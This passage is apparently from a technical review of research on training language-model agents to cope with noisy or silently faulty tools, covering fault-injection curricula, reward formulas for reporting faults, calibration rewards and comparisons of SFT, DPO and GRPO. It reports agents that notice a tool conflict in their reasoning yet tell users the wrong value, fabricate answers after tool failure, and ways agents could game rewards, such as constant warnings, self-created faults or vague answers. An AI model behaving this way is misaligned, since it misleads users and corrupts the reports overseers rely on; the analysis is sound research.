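| No training | 11.75 | 13.75 |

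The proportion of noisy rollouts mattered far more than the schedule. An agent trained with noise in every rollout did worse than one trained without noise, even on the noisy test, and barely improved on the untrained model. Keeping the difficulty constant lowered the noisy test score by only 1.5 points, or six successes in 400 attempts, which could easily be chance.

Constant noise may have caused the poor result by making successes too rare, though the benchmark figures only partly support this. Before training, the model completed 11.75% of the noisy tasks and 13.75% of the clean ones, so noise as severe as the benchmark's would have removed few successes. The noise in training may have been harsher. Another possibility is that a noisy failure gives little information about what the agent did wrong, and without clean rollouts the agent never gets clearer feedback.

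The same figures show a weakness in the rule for raising noise. The untrained model's gap on the Delivery tasks is 2 points, already below the threshold of 0.05, because the model rarely succeeds with or without noise. The rule would therefore raise the noise before the model has learned anything. The 8B model starts below the threshold in four of the six domains. The model trained with noise in every rollout also has a small gap, 1.5 points, but it performs worst of the trained models. A researcher who adopts the rule should also require a minimum success rate on clean tasks before raising the noise, or divide the gap by that rate.

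### LongCat's noise training

A few months before NoisyAgent, the Chinese company Meituan used a similar curriculum to train a much larger model, LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601, which has 560 billion parameters, about 27 billion of them active for each token. The Meituan LongCat Team's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes adding user and tool noise during reinforcement learning. The noise starts mild and becomes more difficult and varied as the gap between the model's clean and noisy performance narrows.

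| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Trained without noise | Trained with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| VitaBench, clean | 10.0 | 28.6 | 29.3 |
| VitaBench, noisy | 6.3 | 13.3 | 20.5 |
| τ²-Bench, clean | 78.8 | 87.1 | 88.2 |
| τ²-Bench, noisy | 58.8 | 62.2 | 67.1 |

Training without noise raised the clean VitaBench score by 18.6 points but the noisy score by only 7.0. Training with noise raised the noisy score by 14.2 points and, as with the Qwen models, left the clean score close to what training without noise achieved. The method therefore seems to work at very different model sizes, and it still helps when the agent is already good at the task.

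This result isn't an independent replication. Eight of NoisyAgent's twelve authors appear among LongCat's contributors, several of them work at Meituan, and the LongCat team built its own noisy tests. The LongCat report also omits the threshold, the share of noisy rollouts and the variation between training runs, so other researchers couldn't reproduce the schedule from it.

Even after training, LongCat scored 21 points lower on the noisy τ²-Bench than on the clean one. Gemini 3 Pro dropped further, from 90.7 to 57.3, but it had presumably not been trained on this kind of noise, so the comparison favours LongCat.

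### Random tool failures at a fixed rate

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun et al., 2026) examines how many tool failures an agent can tolerate during training. The agents plan trips in TravelPlanner, a simulated travel agency with tools for finding flights, hotels and restaurants. A plan succeeds only if it makes sense as an itinerary and meets all the customer's requirements, such as the budget.

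During training, each tool call had a fixed chance of returning a message that the tool was unavailable. The researchers varied this chance from 0% to 10% and kept everything else the same. They then tested each agent with tools that always worked. This test measures how the failures in training affected performance with working tools, but it can't show whether the agents became better at handling failures.

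The 3-billion-parameter model scored about the same on the clean test when the failure rate in training was 5% or less. At 10%, it learned more slowly and less steadily, and its final scores were clearly lower on every measure. Wu and colleagues suggest that frequent failures kept the agent from completing enough plans, so it received too few rewards to learn from.

A failure rate of 10% sounds modest, but it applies to every call. The successful example plans that the researchers used for earlier training had an average of 9.2 tool calls. In a rollout of that length, the chance of at least one failure is:

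1 − (1 − failure rate)^9.2

This gives about 38% of rollouts with at least one fault at a failure rate of 5%, and 62% at 10%. The damage therefore appeared when most rollouts probably contained a fault. That fits with NoisyAgent's limit of half, although the two experiments differ in too many ways to establish a general boundary. Researchers who choose a failure rate per call should at least calculate the share of rollouts it will affect.

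Wu and colleagues also compared all eight rollouts of a task in one group, regardless of which ones had met a failure. A rollout could look better than the others just because its tools had worked. Separate normalization is meant to solve this problem, which may have contributed to the slower learning at 10%.

### Training on tool faults without user noise

NoisyAgent and LongCat both combine user noise and tool noise, so their results can't show how much the agents learned about faulty tools. The agents might have improved mainly by learning to handle vague customers. The two kinds of noise are easy to test separately, as Wang and colleagues did for more than 20 models. GPT-5.2's score on τ²-Bench fell from 81% to 72% with user noise and to 61% with tool noise. Tool noise also hurt every other model more than user noise did. But Chen and colleagues report only combined scores for the models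 they trained.

*Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a separate project at Amazon, trained agents on tool faults only, without altering the customer. It used six explicit errors and three silent faults: partial data, outdated values and factual errors. A call that returns an explicit error never runs, so an agent can safely repeat it.

*Training Language-Model Agents with Injected Tool Faults* also controlled whether each task could still be solved. In some episodes, the original tool remained available, so retrying could work. In others, it was blocked throughout, and the agent had to switch to an equivalent tool. In the rest, every useful tool was blocked, and the agent was supposed to stop. Episodes that required switching or stopping became more common as training went on.

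During training, the agent's prompt included guidance that listed alternative tools, set rules for retrying, checking and giving up, and gave statistics on how often the agent had recovered from each error. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B with and without both the training and the guidance, on 402 shop tasks that it hadn't seen in training. Each call to an unblocked tool had a 40% chance of a fault, up to five faults per episode.

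| Agent | Clean test | Faulty test |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 64.3% | 20.1% |
| Untrained, with guidance | 65.3% | 36.9% |
| Trained, without guidance | 64.5% | 26.4% |
| Trained, with guidance | 63.9% | 40.8% |

Training alone added 6.3 points under faults and left clean performance unchanged, while the guidance alone added 16.8 points. As with PALADIN's recovery dictionary, much of the gain came from help at run time. The guidance also benefited from reliable feedback that a deployed agent would seldom get, because its statistics changed after each test episode according to whether the agent had succeeded. An 8B model showed the same pattern with smaller gains, 4.1 points from training and 6.0 from guidance.

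In the Amazon team's training, clean performance held up with faults in up to 40% of calls, while 10% was enough to harm Wu and colleagues' agent. The Amazon team limited the number of faults per episode, mixed in clean rollouts, and gave the agent guidance on what to do. They also gave partial credit for correct steps in failed attempts. Without it, 38% of the training tasks would have given every attempt the same reward, and GRPO-style methods can't learn from such tasks. Even so, training collapsed within 25 to 30 iterations unless they penalized drift from the original model. So the tolerable fault rate depends on the rest of the training setup.

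The results by type of fault are the closest of these experiments to a test of silent faults. The table gives task completion in percent for six of the nine types:

| Fault | Untrained | With guidance | Trained, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 12.4 | 32.5 | 38.1 |
| Server error | 6.2 | 31.2 | 34.8 |
| Changed tool format | 14.9 | 27.5 | 40.0 |
| Partial data | 20.6 | 29.1 | 33.6 |
| Outdated value | 28.9 | 31.6 | 37.0 |
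| Factual error | 33.8 | 29.2 | 39.8 |

Training and guidance together raised completion by 23 to 29 points for the explicit errors but only 6 to 13 points for the silent faults. Most of this difference comes from the guidance, which helped when there was an error to look up but seems to have slightly lowered completion when a tool returned a false fact. Training added about 7 points on average for both groups.

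That is only weak evidence that reinforcement learning helps with silent faults as much as with explicit errors. One episode could contain several types of fault, so if an agent met a timeout and a false price in the same task, better handling of the timeout alone could raise the score for factual errors. The scores also don't measure whether the agent detected a fault, and there was only one training run per model. A clearer test would use silent faults alone and record whether the wrong value reached the answer, as in Yang and colleagues' experiments with search.

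The reward may also limit what these agents learn about faults. In the episodes where every useful tool was blocked, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues gave no credit for stopping. An agent that told the customer about the outage could earn only partial credit for its earlier steps, the same as an agent that took those steps and then claimed the order had gone through.

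## Rewarding the agent for reporting a fault

Rewards for completing tasks, like the Amazon team's, tend to give an agent nothing extra for reporting that a tool has failed. Agents sometimes notice a fault and don't report it, so training that only improves detection could leave the user with the same wrong answer.

### Noticing without telling

Yang and colleagues examined the reasoning that six models wrote just before giving users a plausible wrong value. A language model judged whether the reasoning called a tool return wrong, suspicious or inconsistent with something else. A separate judgement, made from the final answer alone, recorded whether the user received a warning. These are the results for four of the models:

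| Model | Tool | Runs with readable reasoning | Mentioned a conflict | Warned the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Think | Code executor | 355 of 355 | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-235B-Think | Code executor | 173 of 173 | 96.0% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-Think | Search | 731 of 731 | 49.9% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-235B-Think | Search | 670 of 670 | 59.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Code executor | 368 of 439 | 4.1% | 0.0% |
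| GPT-5.4-mini | Search | 418 of 639 | 14.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Search | 43 of 519 | 62.8% | 0.0% |

In the order task, an agent following the Qwen pattern would work out 408, note that the calculator's 480 doesn't match, and then tell the customer that the order costs $480.

Only the Qwen models expose their full reasoning. GPT and Gemini provide summaries, so GPT's low rates may reflect what the summaries left out. Gemini's high rate comes from only 43 runs. The Qwen figures are probably somewhat too high, because remarks about rounding or formatting also counted as conflicts. Human reviewers disagreed with about 16% of the conflicts the judge found in search runs, and they didn't check any code-executor runs. But the larger Qwen model also wrote down the correct value in 64.2% of its code-executor runs, and errors in judging conflicts are less likely to explain that result.

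Across all 14 models and both tools, 4.2% of the answers that contained a wrong value came with a warning. This average includes conspicuous errors, such as "11" for the German chancellor. Muse-Glimmer-30B supplied two-thirds of all the warnings, and without it the average falls to 1.5%. It warned the user in 53.3% of its search answers that contained a wrong value. DeepSeek-V4-Flash warned in about 10% of such answers, and GPT-5.4-nano gave no warning in 2,462 answers.

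Agents sometimes show no sign of noticing a fault. When a tool returned truncated or malformed data, Kaynar and colleagues found that agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs, and 27.8% of those runs ended in a fabricated answer. We can't tell from the number of repeated calls what an agent noticed, but a truncated table often contains no sign that data is missing. A reward for reporting faults can help directly only when the agent has some reason to suspect one.

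Agents may also sometimes stay silent because they have no obvious place to report a failure. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini-2.5-flash for exact values from fictional company systems, such as an account balance, and made every tool result unusable. They counted an answer as dishonest if it asserted a value that the result couldn't support, or blamed a made-up restriction. With a typical deployment prompt, the model was never dishonest when the result had the status "error". When the status was "ok" but the value was redacted, it was dishonest 45.3% of the time.

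Sethi and colleagues then added one sentence to the prompt, requiring the model to declare the retrieval OK or FAILED before answering. Dishonest answers fell from 14.10% to 0.87% without any training. Most of these returns were visibly broken, though, and a model could easily declare a plausible but wrong value such as 480 to be OK. A model that always wrote FAILED would also score perfectly on these items, so the method needs testing on correct returns too. A fixed status line is useful for training because a program can score it without a language-model judge.

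### What the probes found

Yang and colleagues also used *linear probes* to look for signs of the fault inside three models. A linear probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of a model's internal activations. They recorded the activations after the model read the code executor's first return and before it wrote anything else. They then trained the probes to separate correct returns from corrupted ones, using only runs in which the model had accepted the value.

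The probes separated corrupted returns from correct ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.997 for Qwen3-30B, 0.993 for GPT-OSS-20B and 1.000 for Gemma-4-31B. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen corrupted return higher than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing would give 0.5. Each probe was tested only on problems that were not used to fit it, which rules out simple memorization.

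The activations therefore contain information that distinguishes corrupted returns from correct ones, even when the model accepts both. That doesn't mean the model understands that the value is wrong, because the researchers supplied the labels and a probe will use any feature that correlates with them. Their corruption rule reversed signs, changed some values as much as a hundredfold, and could add decimal places. Activations that encode only "negative number" or "many decimals" could therefore account for much of the probe's accuracy.

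The choice of runs may also have helped the probe. The correct group covered all or most of the 300 problems, but the corrupted group included only problems on which the model had accepted a wrong value. Gemma accepted no plausible wrong values in addition or modulo problems, so the type of problem was itself a clue to the group. A harder test would train the probe on one kind of corruption, evaluate it on another, and include correct values that look odd.

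Even a probe that tracked wrongness would show only that the information is present, not that the model uses it when it writes the answer. Steering the activations towards the "corrupted" side reduced adoption in some cases, but not reliably. Still, the results allow for the hopeful possibility that training only has to connect information the model already has to what it tells the user.

### When reporting pays

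A small calculation shows when a reward encourages reporting. Suppose the agent either accepts a return and answers with it, or reports a fault and gives no answer. Accepting earns 1 if the return is right and costs L if it is wrong. Reporting earns g if there is a fault and costs c if there isn't:

| | Return is right | Return is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent accepts it | 1 | −L |
| Agent reports a fault | −c | g |

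If the probability of a fault is p, the average rewards are:

accepting = (1 − p) − pL

reporting = pg − (1 − p)c

Reporting earns more when:

p > (1 + c) / (1 + c + g + L)

The agent doesn't calculate this, but reinforcement learning pushes its behaviour in that direction. The threshold depends strongly on the three numbers:

| L | g | c | Report when the probability of a fault exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
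| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% (never) |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 33% |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 17% |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 71% |

The first row is a reward for correct answers alone, which Yang and colleagues used for GRPO. A report and a wrong answer both earn zero, so an agent gains nothing by reporting a fault, even if it is certain the calculator is wrong. If there is any chance that 480 is right, answering 480 earns more on average than reporting the fault.

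The share of faulty returns in training also affects what the agent learns. With L = g = 1 and c = 0, if half the returns are faulty and the agent can't tell which, reporting every return earns an average of 0.5, while accepting every return earns an average of zero. The agent therefore learns to report everything.

That habit would work badly in normal use. In Kraishan's experiment, agents objected to 58.8% of silent faults and 26.8% of fault-free returns. At those rates, 69% of objections would be justified if half of all returns were faulty, but only about 2% would be justified if 1% of returns were faulty. Researchers who train with many faults therefore need a higher c, or a later stage of training with a realistic fault rate.

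### How agents can exploit the reward

A positive g can lead to constant warnings. The calculation above assumes that a report replaces the answer, but an agent could answer normally and add "this figure may be wrong" every time. It would keep the reward for correct answers and also collect g whenever there was a fault. Adding the warning raises the expected reward whenever pg is greater than (1 − p)c, which is always the case if c is zero. If 30% of returns are faulty and g is 1, c must be above 0.43 to remove the incentive to warn every time.

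Requiring a specific report also helps, such as one that names the tool, the suspect value and the reason for doubting it. *Aegis* (2025) uses a similar safeguard when training a separate model to diagnose failures in groups of agents. That model earns credit for naming the faulty agent and the type of error, and loses points for duplicate or excessive answers.

An agent could also create faults to report. It might misspell an argument, get an error and receive g for reporting it. To prevent this, researchers can give g only for faults that the environment injected, since they have a record of those.

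The penalty L discourages wrong answers, but an agent can avoid it by being vague. "Between $400 and $500" contains neither 408 nor 480, so a program that searches for the wrong value would find nothing to penalize. The grader should treat such an answer as a failure to answer. Making L very large is also a problem, because reporting then becomes worthwhile even when the agent has only slight doubts.

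The penalty c discourages false alarms, but if it is too high, the agent will not report faults it suspects. With L = g = 1 and c = 4, an agent that is 60% sure the calculator is wrong still gets a higher expected reward by passing along the 480 than by reporting a fault.

Kaynar and colleagues tested a checker that shows why c can't simply be zero. In an early version, a language model judged whether an agent's final answer was fabricated. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 were against wrong answers and 39 against correct ones. They replaced most of this judgement with code that, among other things, checks whether the answer's main values appear in any tool output. This check catches invented numbers, but it would approve 480 because the calculator returned it.

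An agent can exploit even the reward of 1 for accepting a correct return if faults are rare. With faults in 5% of returns and L = 1, an agent that accepts everything receives an average reward of 0.90 and has little to gain from learning to check.

### Rewarding a check followed by an answer

Reporting the fault is often the second-best response. If the calculator returns 480, the customer would rather hear that the order costs $408 than that the calculator is broken. The reward should therefore include a third option, verifying the value and then answering.

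Suppose a check always reveals the right answer but reduces the reward by k. Verifying then yields 1 − k whether or not there is a fault. With L = g = 1, c = 0 and k = 0.1, verifying has the highest expected reward when the probability of a fault is between 5% and 90%. Accepting is better below that range, and reporting without checking is better above it. If no check is available, the threshold for reporting is 33%, as before.

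A reward for correct answers alone could teach an agent to check its tools. With L, g and c at zero and the same penalty for checking, verifying increases the expected reward when the probability of a fault is above 10%. The agent still wouldn't learn to admit that it can't confirm a value.

If a report earned the same reward as a correct answer, the agent would have no reason to work out 408. A sensible ranking, from highest reward to lowest, would be a correct answer with a note about the fault, a correct answer without the note, an honest report with no answer, and the wrong answer. The bonus for the note should be small and given only when a fault actually occurred.

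Researchers should reward the result of a check rather than the check itself, or the agent may learn to repeat pointless calls. *SENTINEL* (2026), a method that trains tool-using agents partly on new tasks generated to target their failures, penalizes consecutive calls that make no meaningful progress in the task's state. Researchers should use such a penalty carefully when tools may be faulty, because looking up a price in a second source changes nothing in the database but may be the check the agent needs.

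### Training agents to state their confidence

Researchers can also reward an agent for saying how sure it is. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained agents for both accuracy and *calibration*. An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct.

They began by comparing Qwen2.5-3B without tools, with tools, and after ordinary reinforcement learning with tools. They measured each version's average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, on questions that all three got wrong. On one set of factual questions, where the tool was web search, confidence rose from 0.879 without tools to 0.901 with tools and 0.948 after reinforcement learning. On a set of mathematics problems, where the tool was a code interpreter, it fell from 0.971 to 0.913 and then 0.890.

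Xuan and colleagues suggest that code gives the agent visible evidence of failure, such as an error message, while a search nearly always returns something. The tasks and training methods also differed, so the tool may not explain the whole contrast. The interpreter in these tests also worked properly, and one that silently returned wrong numbers would give the agent no visible evidence of failure.

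Their first reward combines correctness with the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate confidence:

reward = correct − λ × (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, q is the stated confidence, and λ sets the weight of calibration. An agent with probability s of being right maximizes its average reward by stating q = s, which gives s − λs(1 − s).

With λ = 1, this simplifies to s². Raising the chance of success on a hard question from zero to 10% adds only 0.01 to the reward, compared with 0.07 when λ = 1/3. The agent therefore has little reason to try. It can also avoid any penalty for an answer it knows is wrong by stating zero confidence.

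The second design, the Margin-Separated Calibration Reward, keeps correct and wrong answers apart:

correct answer: 1 + β₁ × (1 − (1 − q)²)

wrong answer: −β₂ × q²

A correct answer always earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. If β₁ and β₂ both equal β, the design is a rescaled version of the first, because dividing the rewards by 1 + β gives the first formula with λ = β/(1 + β). GRPO rescales the rewards in each group, so β = 0.5 should train the agent almost exactly as λ = 1/3 does. If β₁ and β₂ differ, the agent no longer earns the most by stating its true chance of being right.

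The agents trained with a local search engine that searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The table shows accuracy and calibration error on 1,000 factual questions from outside the training sets. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after sorting the answers into ten groups by confidence.

| Model | Ordinary reward | Brier, λ = 1 | Brier, λ = 1/3 | Margin-separated |
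|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 34.8% / 0.610 | 21.2% / 0.027 | 35.8% / 0.203 | 36.6% / 0.192 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.7% / 0.441 | 24.4% / 0.050 | 40.5% / 0.177 | 40.9% / 0.150 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.2% / 0.287 | 33.1% / 0.036 | 40.1% / 0.127 | 41.8% / 0.106 |

With λ = 1, the agents were best calibrated but much less accurate, which Xuan and colleagues describe as reward hacking. The margin-separated reward cut calibration error by about two-thirds and kept accuracy within two points of the ordinary reward. Its advantage over the Brier reward with λ = 1/3 is small and may come from the choice of weights.

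The agents also got better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The AUROC of their confidence rose from 0.702 to 0.763 for the smallest model under the margin-separated reward, and by similar amounts for the others. AUROC is more relevant to tool faults than calibration error is, because an agent that is right 35% of the time and always states 35% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but the user can't tell which answers to check.

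To test transfer, the researchers replaced the local search engine with a commercial web-search service that returned noisier results. The agents trained with the margin-separated reward remained better calibrated than those trained with the ordinary one, and their accuracy was almost the same (76.18% for both 3B agents, for example). Accuracy was far higher than with the old copy of Wikipedia, so the live web was more informative despite the noise. The test didn't include deliberately false results. In separate training with a code interpreter, the margin-separated reward also cut calibration error from 0.151 to 0.057 on one set of mathematics problems.

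### Confidence and fault reports

An agent's stated confidence describes its answer, so it can't replace a report that a tool is faulty. An agent that catches the calculator's mistake and works out 408 should be very confident in its answer, but it should still say that the calculator is broken. If an agent states 40% confidence, it may have found a fault or the question may just be hard, so the user can't tell which tool, if any, to stop using.

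Calibration also depends on the training data. If search results are nearly always accurate during training, the agent can learn to be highly confident in clear results, even when they are false. A direct test would use a calibration reward in an environment with silent faults and separately measure how often the agent identifies the faulty tool result.

Direct rewards for reporting ordinary tool faults seem to be rare. The closest example, *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), covers malicious tools. When a tool's output tries to trigger a sensitive operation, the reward favours alerting the user and not passing on the malicious content. When the request and the tool are both harmless, it favours calling the tool without asking the user to double-check, which discourages constant warnings. The same two-sided design could suit faulty tools, but faults would be harder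 to detect, because a wrong total looks like any other total, whereas a malicious instruction is visible in the text.

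## Training recipes compared on plausible wrong search results

An agent that states its confidence accurately may still repeat a false search result. Yang and colleagues tested whether training prevents this by training three models with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), DPO and GRPO, then measuring how often a plausible wrong value from a search still reached the final answer. The effects were small and inconsistent, and a short prompt did about as well as the best training. By contrast, other researchers report large gains for explicit errors.

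### The training data and the test

The training questions came from PopQA, a public set of factual questions, and from three sources of facts that change over time (Wikidata, TempLAMA and TimeQA). Yang and colleagues paired these questions with synthetic search results. They trained small LoRA adapters for Qwen3-30B, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B, starting from the original model for each recipe.

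| Recipe | Training data | What the training favours |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 194 successful runs with correct results | Imitating those runs |
| SFT with resistance examples | The same 194 runs, plus 64 in which Qwen3-30B resisted a wrong result | Imitating both kinds of run |
| DPO | 327 pairs of responses to the same wrong result | Resisting the result over adopting it |
| GRPO | 452 questions, each with correct and with corrupted results | Answering correctly in both cases |

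Plain SFT is a control because its examples contain no wrong results. In a resistance example, the search results might name a former German chancellor, but the agent still names the current one. For GRPO, the model writes four answers to each prompt, which already contains the search results. A Qwen model wrote the SFT and DPO examples, and the other two models trained on the same examples.

The test used the 418 questions from the earlier search experiment, taken from the public FreshQA collection. Of the answers, 147 never change, 127 change slowly and 144 change quickly. Each model answered every question once with correct search results and once with results edited to support a plausible wrong answer.

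Yang and colleagues also retested the untrained models, using stored search results and one run per question instead of three. Compared with the main evaluation, adoption was about a point higher for Qwen (83.1%) and Gemma (67.2%), but for GPT-OSS it fell from 81.4% to 68.8%. The change in test conditions is the likely reason, but Yang and colleagues don't say which part of it mattered. This 12.6-point difference between two tests of the same model is twice the largest reduction that any recipe achieved. The published intervals reflect only the choice of questions, so they probably understate the uncertainty.

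### What each recipe changed

The table gives changes from the untrained model in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

| Model | Recipe | Clean accuracy | Adoption of wrong values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | SFT | −1.2 (−4.1 to +1.7) | −1.2 (−5.1 to +2.5) |
| Qwen3-30B | SFT with resistance | −2.2 (−5.0 to +0.7) | −4.5 (−8.1 to −0.8) |
| Qwen3-30B | DPO | −1.7 (−4.5 to +1.2) | −4.8 (−8.8 to −0.6) |
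| Qwen3-30B | GRPO | −0.7 (−3.3 to +1.7) | −2.5 (−6.0 to +1.0) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | SFT | −11.0 (−14.8 to −7.2) | +12.1 (+7.1 to +17.3) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | SFT with resistance | −8.9 (−12.4 to −5.5) | +9.7 (+4.6 to +14.9) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | DPO | −0.7 (−3.1 to +1.7) | −1.4 (−5.9 to +3.2) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | GRPO | +0.2 (−2.2 to +2.6) | +2.4 (−1.6 to +6.6) |
| Gemma-4-31B | SFT | −7.2 (−10.5 to −3.8) | −6.1 (−11.3 to −0.7) |
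| Gemma-4-31B | SFT with resistance | −3.6 (−6.5 to −0.7) | +4.4 (−0.5 to +9.4) |
| Gemma-4-31B | DPO | −0.2 (−0.7 to 0.0) | −1.1 (−3.2 to +0.8) |
| Gemma-4-31B | GRPO | 0.0 (−0.7 to +0.7) | +0.8 (−0.9 to +2.6) |

DPO was the only recipe that made all three models adopt wrong values less often, but two of the three reductions could be due to chance. In DPO's best result, Qwen still adopted 78.4% of the wrong values it received. GRPO largely preserved clean accuracy, but none of its changes in adoption were distinguishable from zero.

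Training Gemma on correct results alone produced the largest reduction, 6.1 points. Those examples include no wrong results to resist, and clean accuracy fell by 7.2 points, so Gemma may simply have become worse at using any search results.

Only three of the twelve adoption intervals lie entirely below zero, and all three come close to it. Their widths imply p-values of about 0.02 each. A strict correction for twelve comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.004. None of the three reductions would meet that threshold, but both increases for GPT-OSS would, so the clearest effects in the experiment are harmful.

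The two SFT recipes differ only by 64 resistance examples, so comparing them shows what those examples contributed. Adding them lowered adoption of wrong results by about 3 points for Qwen and 2 for GPT-OSS but raised it by more than 10 for Gemma. An agent doesn't reliably learn to resist wrong results by imitating a few dozen runs in which another model resisted them.

### On-policy distillation

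Yang and colleagues also tried *on-policy distillation*, in which a student model writes an answer and a teacher model evaluates every token of it. The student therefore learns from situations that its own choices lead to, whereas SFT uses text that someone else wrote. The signal for each token is:

signal = log p(token, according to the teacher) − log p(token, according to the student)

Training makes a token more likely if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does, and less likely if the teacher gives it a lower one. If the student repeats a false search result that the teacher would have rejected, training makes that repetition less likely. But a teacher that also accepts false results would reinforce the error. Yang and colleagues don't name the teacher, so we can't tell how often it accepts wrong results.

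They trained Gemma-4-12B on three mixtures of correct and corrupted search results:

| Corrupted share of training | Clean accuracy | Adoption | Runs in which the wrong value arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 93.1% | 79.1% | 359 of 418 |
| 10% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 175 of 418 |
| 25% | 73.0% | 82.2% | 180 of 418 |
| 80% | 58.6% | 81.3% | 91 of 418 |

The increases in adoption are small enough to be chance, but the losses of 20 to 35 points in clean accuracy are not. The last column suggests that the distilled models often didn't search or searched unsuccessfully. The model trained on the most corrupted results was just as likely as before to repeat a wrong value when it received one, but its adoption would have appeared to fall from 68% to 18% if Yang and colleagues had divided by all 418 questions.

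### Prompts that ask the model to check

Prompting is a natural comparison because it leaves the model unchanged. Yang and colleagues wrote three instructions and tested them on six models, including the three they trained. VERIFY tells the model to make one substantively different follow-up search if a result conflicts with what it knows. COMPARE tells it to compare the result with its own knowledge before answering. DISCLOSE tells it to present the competing claims to the user when the evidence conflicts. These are the average changes for search, in percentage points:

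| Prompt | Clean accuracy | Adoption of wrong values |
|---|---|---|
| VERIFY | −0.1 (−0.9 to +0.7) | −4.0 (−5.5 to −2.4) |
| COMPARE | −3.3 (−4.2 to −2.4) | −5.3 (−7.0 to −3.6) |
| DISCLOSE | −0.9 (−1.9 to −0.1) | −2.9 (−4.5 to −1.4) |

VERIFY offers the best balance among the training recipes. On Qwen3-30B, it lowered adoption of plausible wrong search results by 6.2 points, slightly more than DPO did, but neither had a clear effect on Gemma-4-31B. VERIFY also reduced adoption of wrong results from the code executor and, by 4.0 points, from the sub-agent.

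Almost all of COMPARE's loss of accuracy when search results were correct came from Qwen3-30B, which fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. The other five models stayed within a percentage point of their usual scores. Qwen received the wrong value in only 204 of 418 corrupted runs with COMPARE, compared with 381 with VERIFY, so it may often have answered from memory without searching.

Adoption is an incomplete measure for DISCLOSE because an agent that clearly explains the conflict but settles on the wrong value still counts as having adopted it.

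GPT-OSS-20B accounts for a large part of the average reduction from prompting, with drops of 11 to 14 points under all three prompts. Without it, the average reduction is 2.5 points for VERIFY, 4.0 for COMPARE and 0.7 for DISCLOSE. Yang and colleagues calculated the reductions from the main evaluation, where GPT-OSS adopted 81.4% of wrong values. In the retest for the training experiment, it adopted only 68.8% with no special prompt, about the same as with VERIFY (69.2%). Some of the apparent benefit may therefore come from differences between test runs. However, GPT-OSS stayed at 78% to 83% in another set of single runs, where search results carried reliability labels that the prompt didn't mention.

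Other tests also suggest that prompting is likely to help only modestly. Kraishan's general request to check every tool call had almost no effect on detection. In *DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark for research agents that meet misleading documents, encouraging the agent to keep checking helped somewhat, but most of the tasks the agent could solve with clean evidence remained vulnerable. VERIFY also depends on the model noticing a conflict. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi found a similar limit with optional verifiers for mathematics agents. The verifiers usually worked when agents called them, so the main problem seemed to be that agents often didn't. However, agents may have called them mostly for errors that were easy to spot.

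### A method with larger gains

*EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026), a later paper from a separate team at Tsinghua University, reports a much larger effect from training. The team gave agents questions that take several searches to answer, using a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages to which it had added one, three or eight paraphrased copies of a false claim. The passage with the true answer stayed in the collection, so an agent could find it by searching further. In the FreshQA test, by contrast, the corrupted results contained no detectable form of the right answer.

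The EchoSpec method has two stages. The first is SFT on 3,582 successful runs. While a larger model was producing these runs, its prompt named the articles it should consult, but the researchers removed this hint before training. The second stage is reinforcement learning, with these rewards:

- 1 for a correct answer when the agent has retrieved the true passage, or for declining to answer when the researchers have removed that passage
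- 0.25 for a correct answer without the true passage
- 0 for declining when the evidence is available
- −0.1 for a wrong answer
- a bonus for retrieving the relevant articles, whatever the answer

In this second stage, Yang, Zeng and Li also change how GRPO uses the penalty. They subtract the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward but, unlike standard GRPO, don't divide by the standard deviation. If two of four attempts decline and earn 0 while the other two answer wrongly and earn −0.1, the mean is −0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so the standard formula gives advantages of +1 and −1. A penalty of 10 would give the same advantages, so the size of the penalty has no effect in such groups. With the standard formula, the agents learned within 50 steps to decline 61% to 79% of answerable questions.

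The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. The middle columns give the share of questions that each agent answered correctly without the false copies but answered with the false claim when those copies were present.

| Agent | One false copy | Eight false copies | Found the true passage, eight copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.9% | 58.8% | 7.1% |
| Defensive prompt | 42.1% | 61.0% | 7.9% |
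| TrustRAG, a filter on search results | 35.4% | 22.8% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, correct answers only | 35.2% | 67.7% | 15.9% |
| EchoSpec without the first stage | 45.4% | 69.4% | 9.4% |
| EchoSpec without the second stage | 20.8% | 47.2% | 21.0% |
| Full EchoSpec | 14.3% | 28.9% | 25.8% |

Training can therefore make agents much less likely to accept a plausible false claim, at least when they can find the truth. The gain came largely from better searching. The false copies filled the top search results, and untrained agents usually stopped after one or two queries. Agents that retrieved the true passage rejected the false claim about as often when it appeared in eight copies as when it appeared in one.

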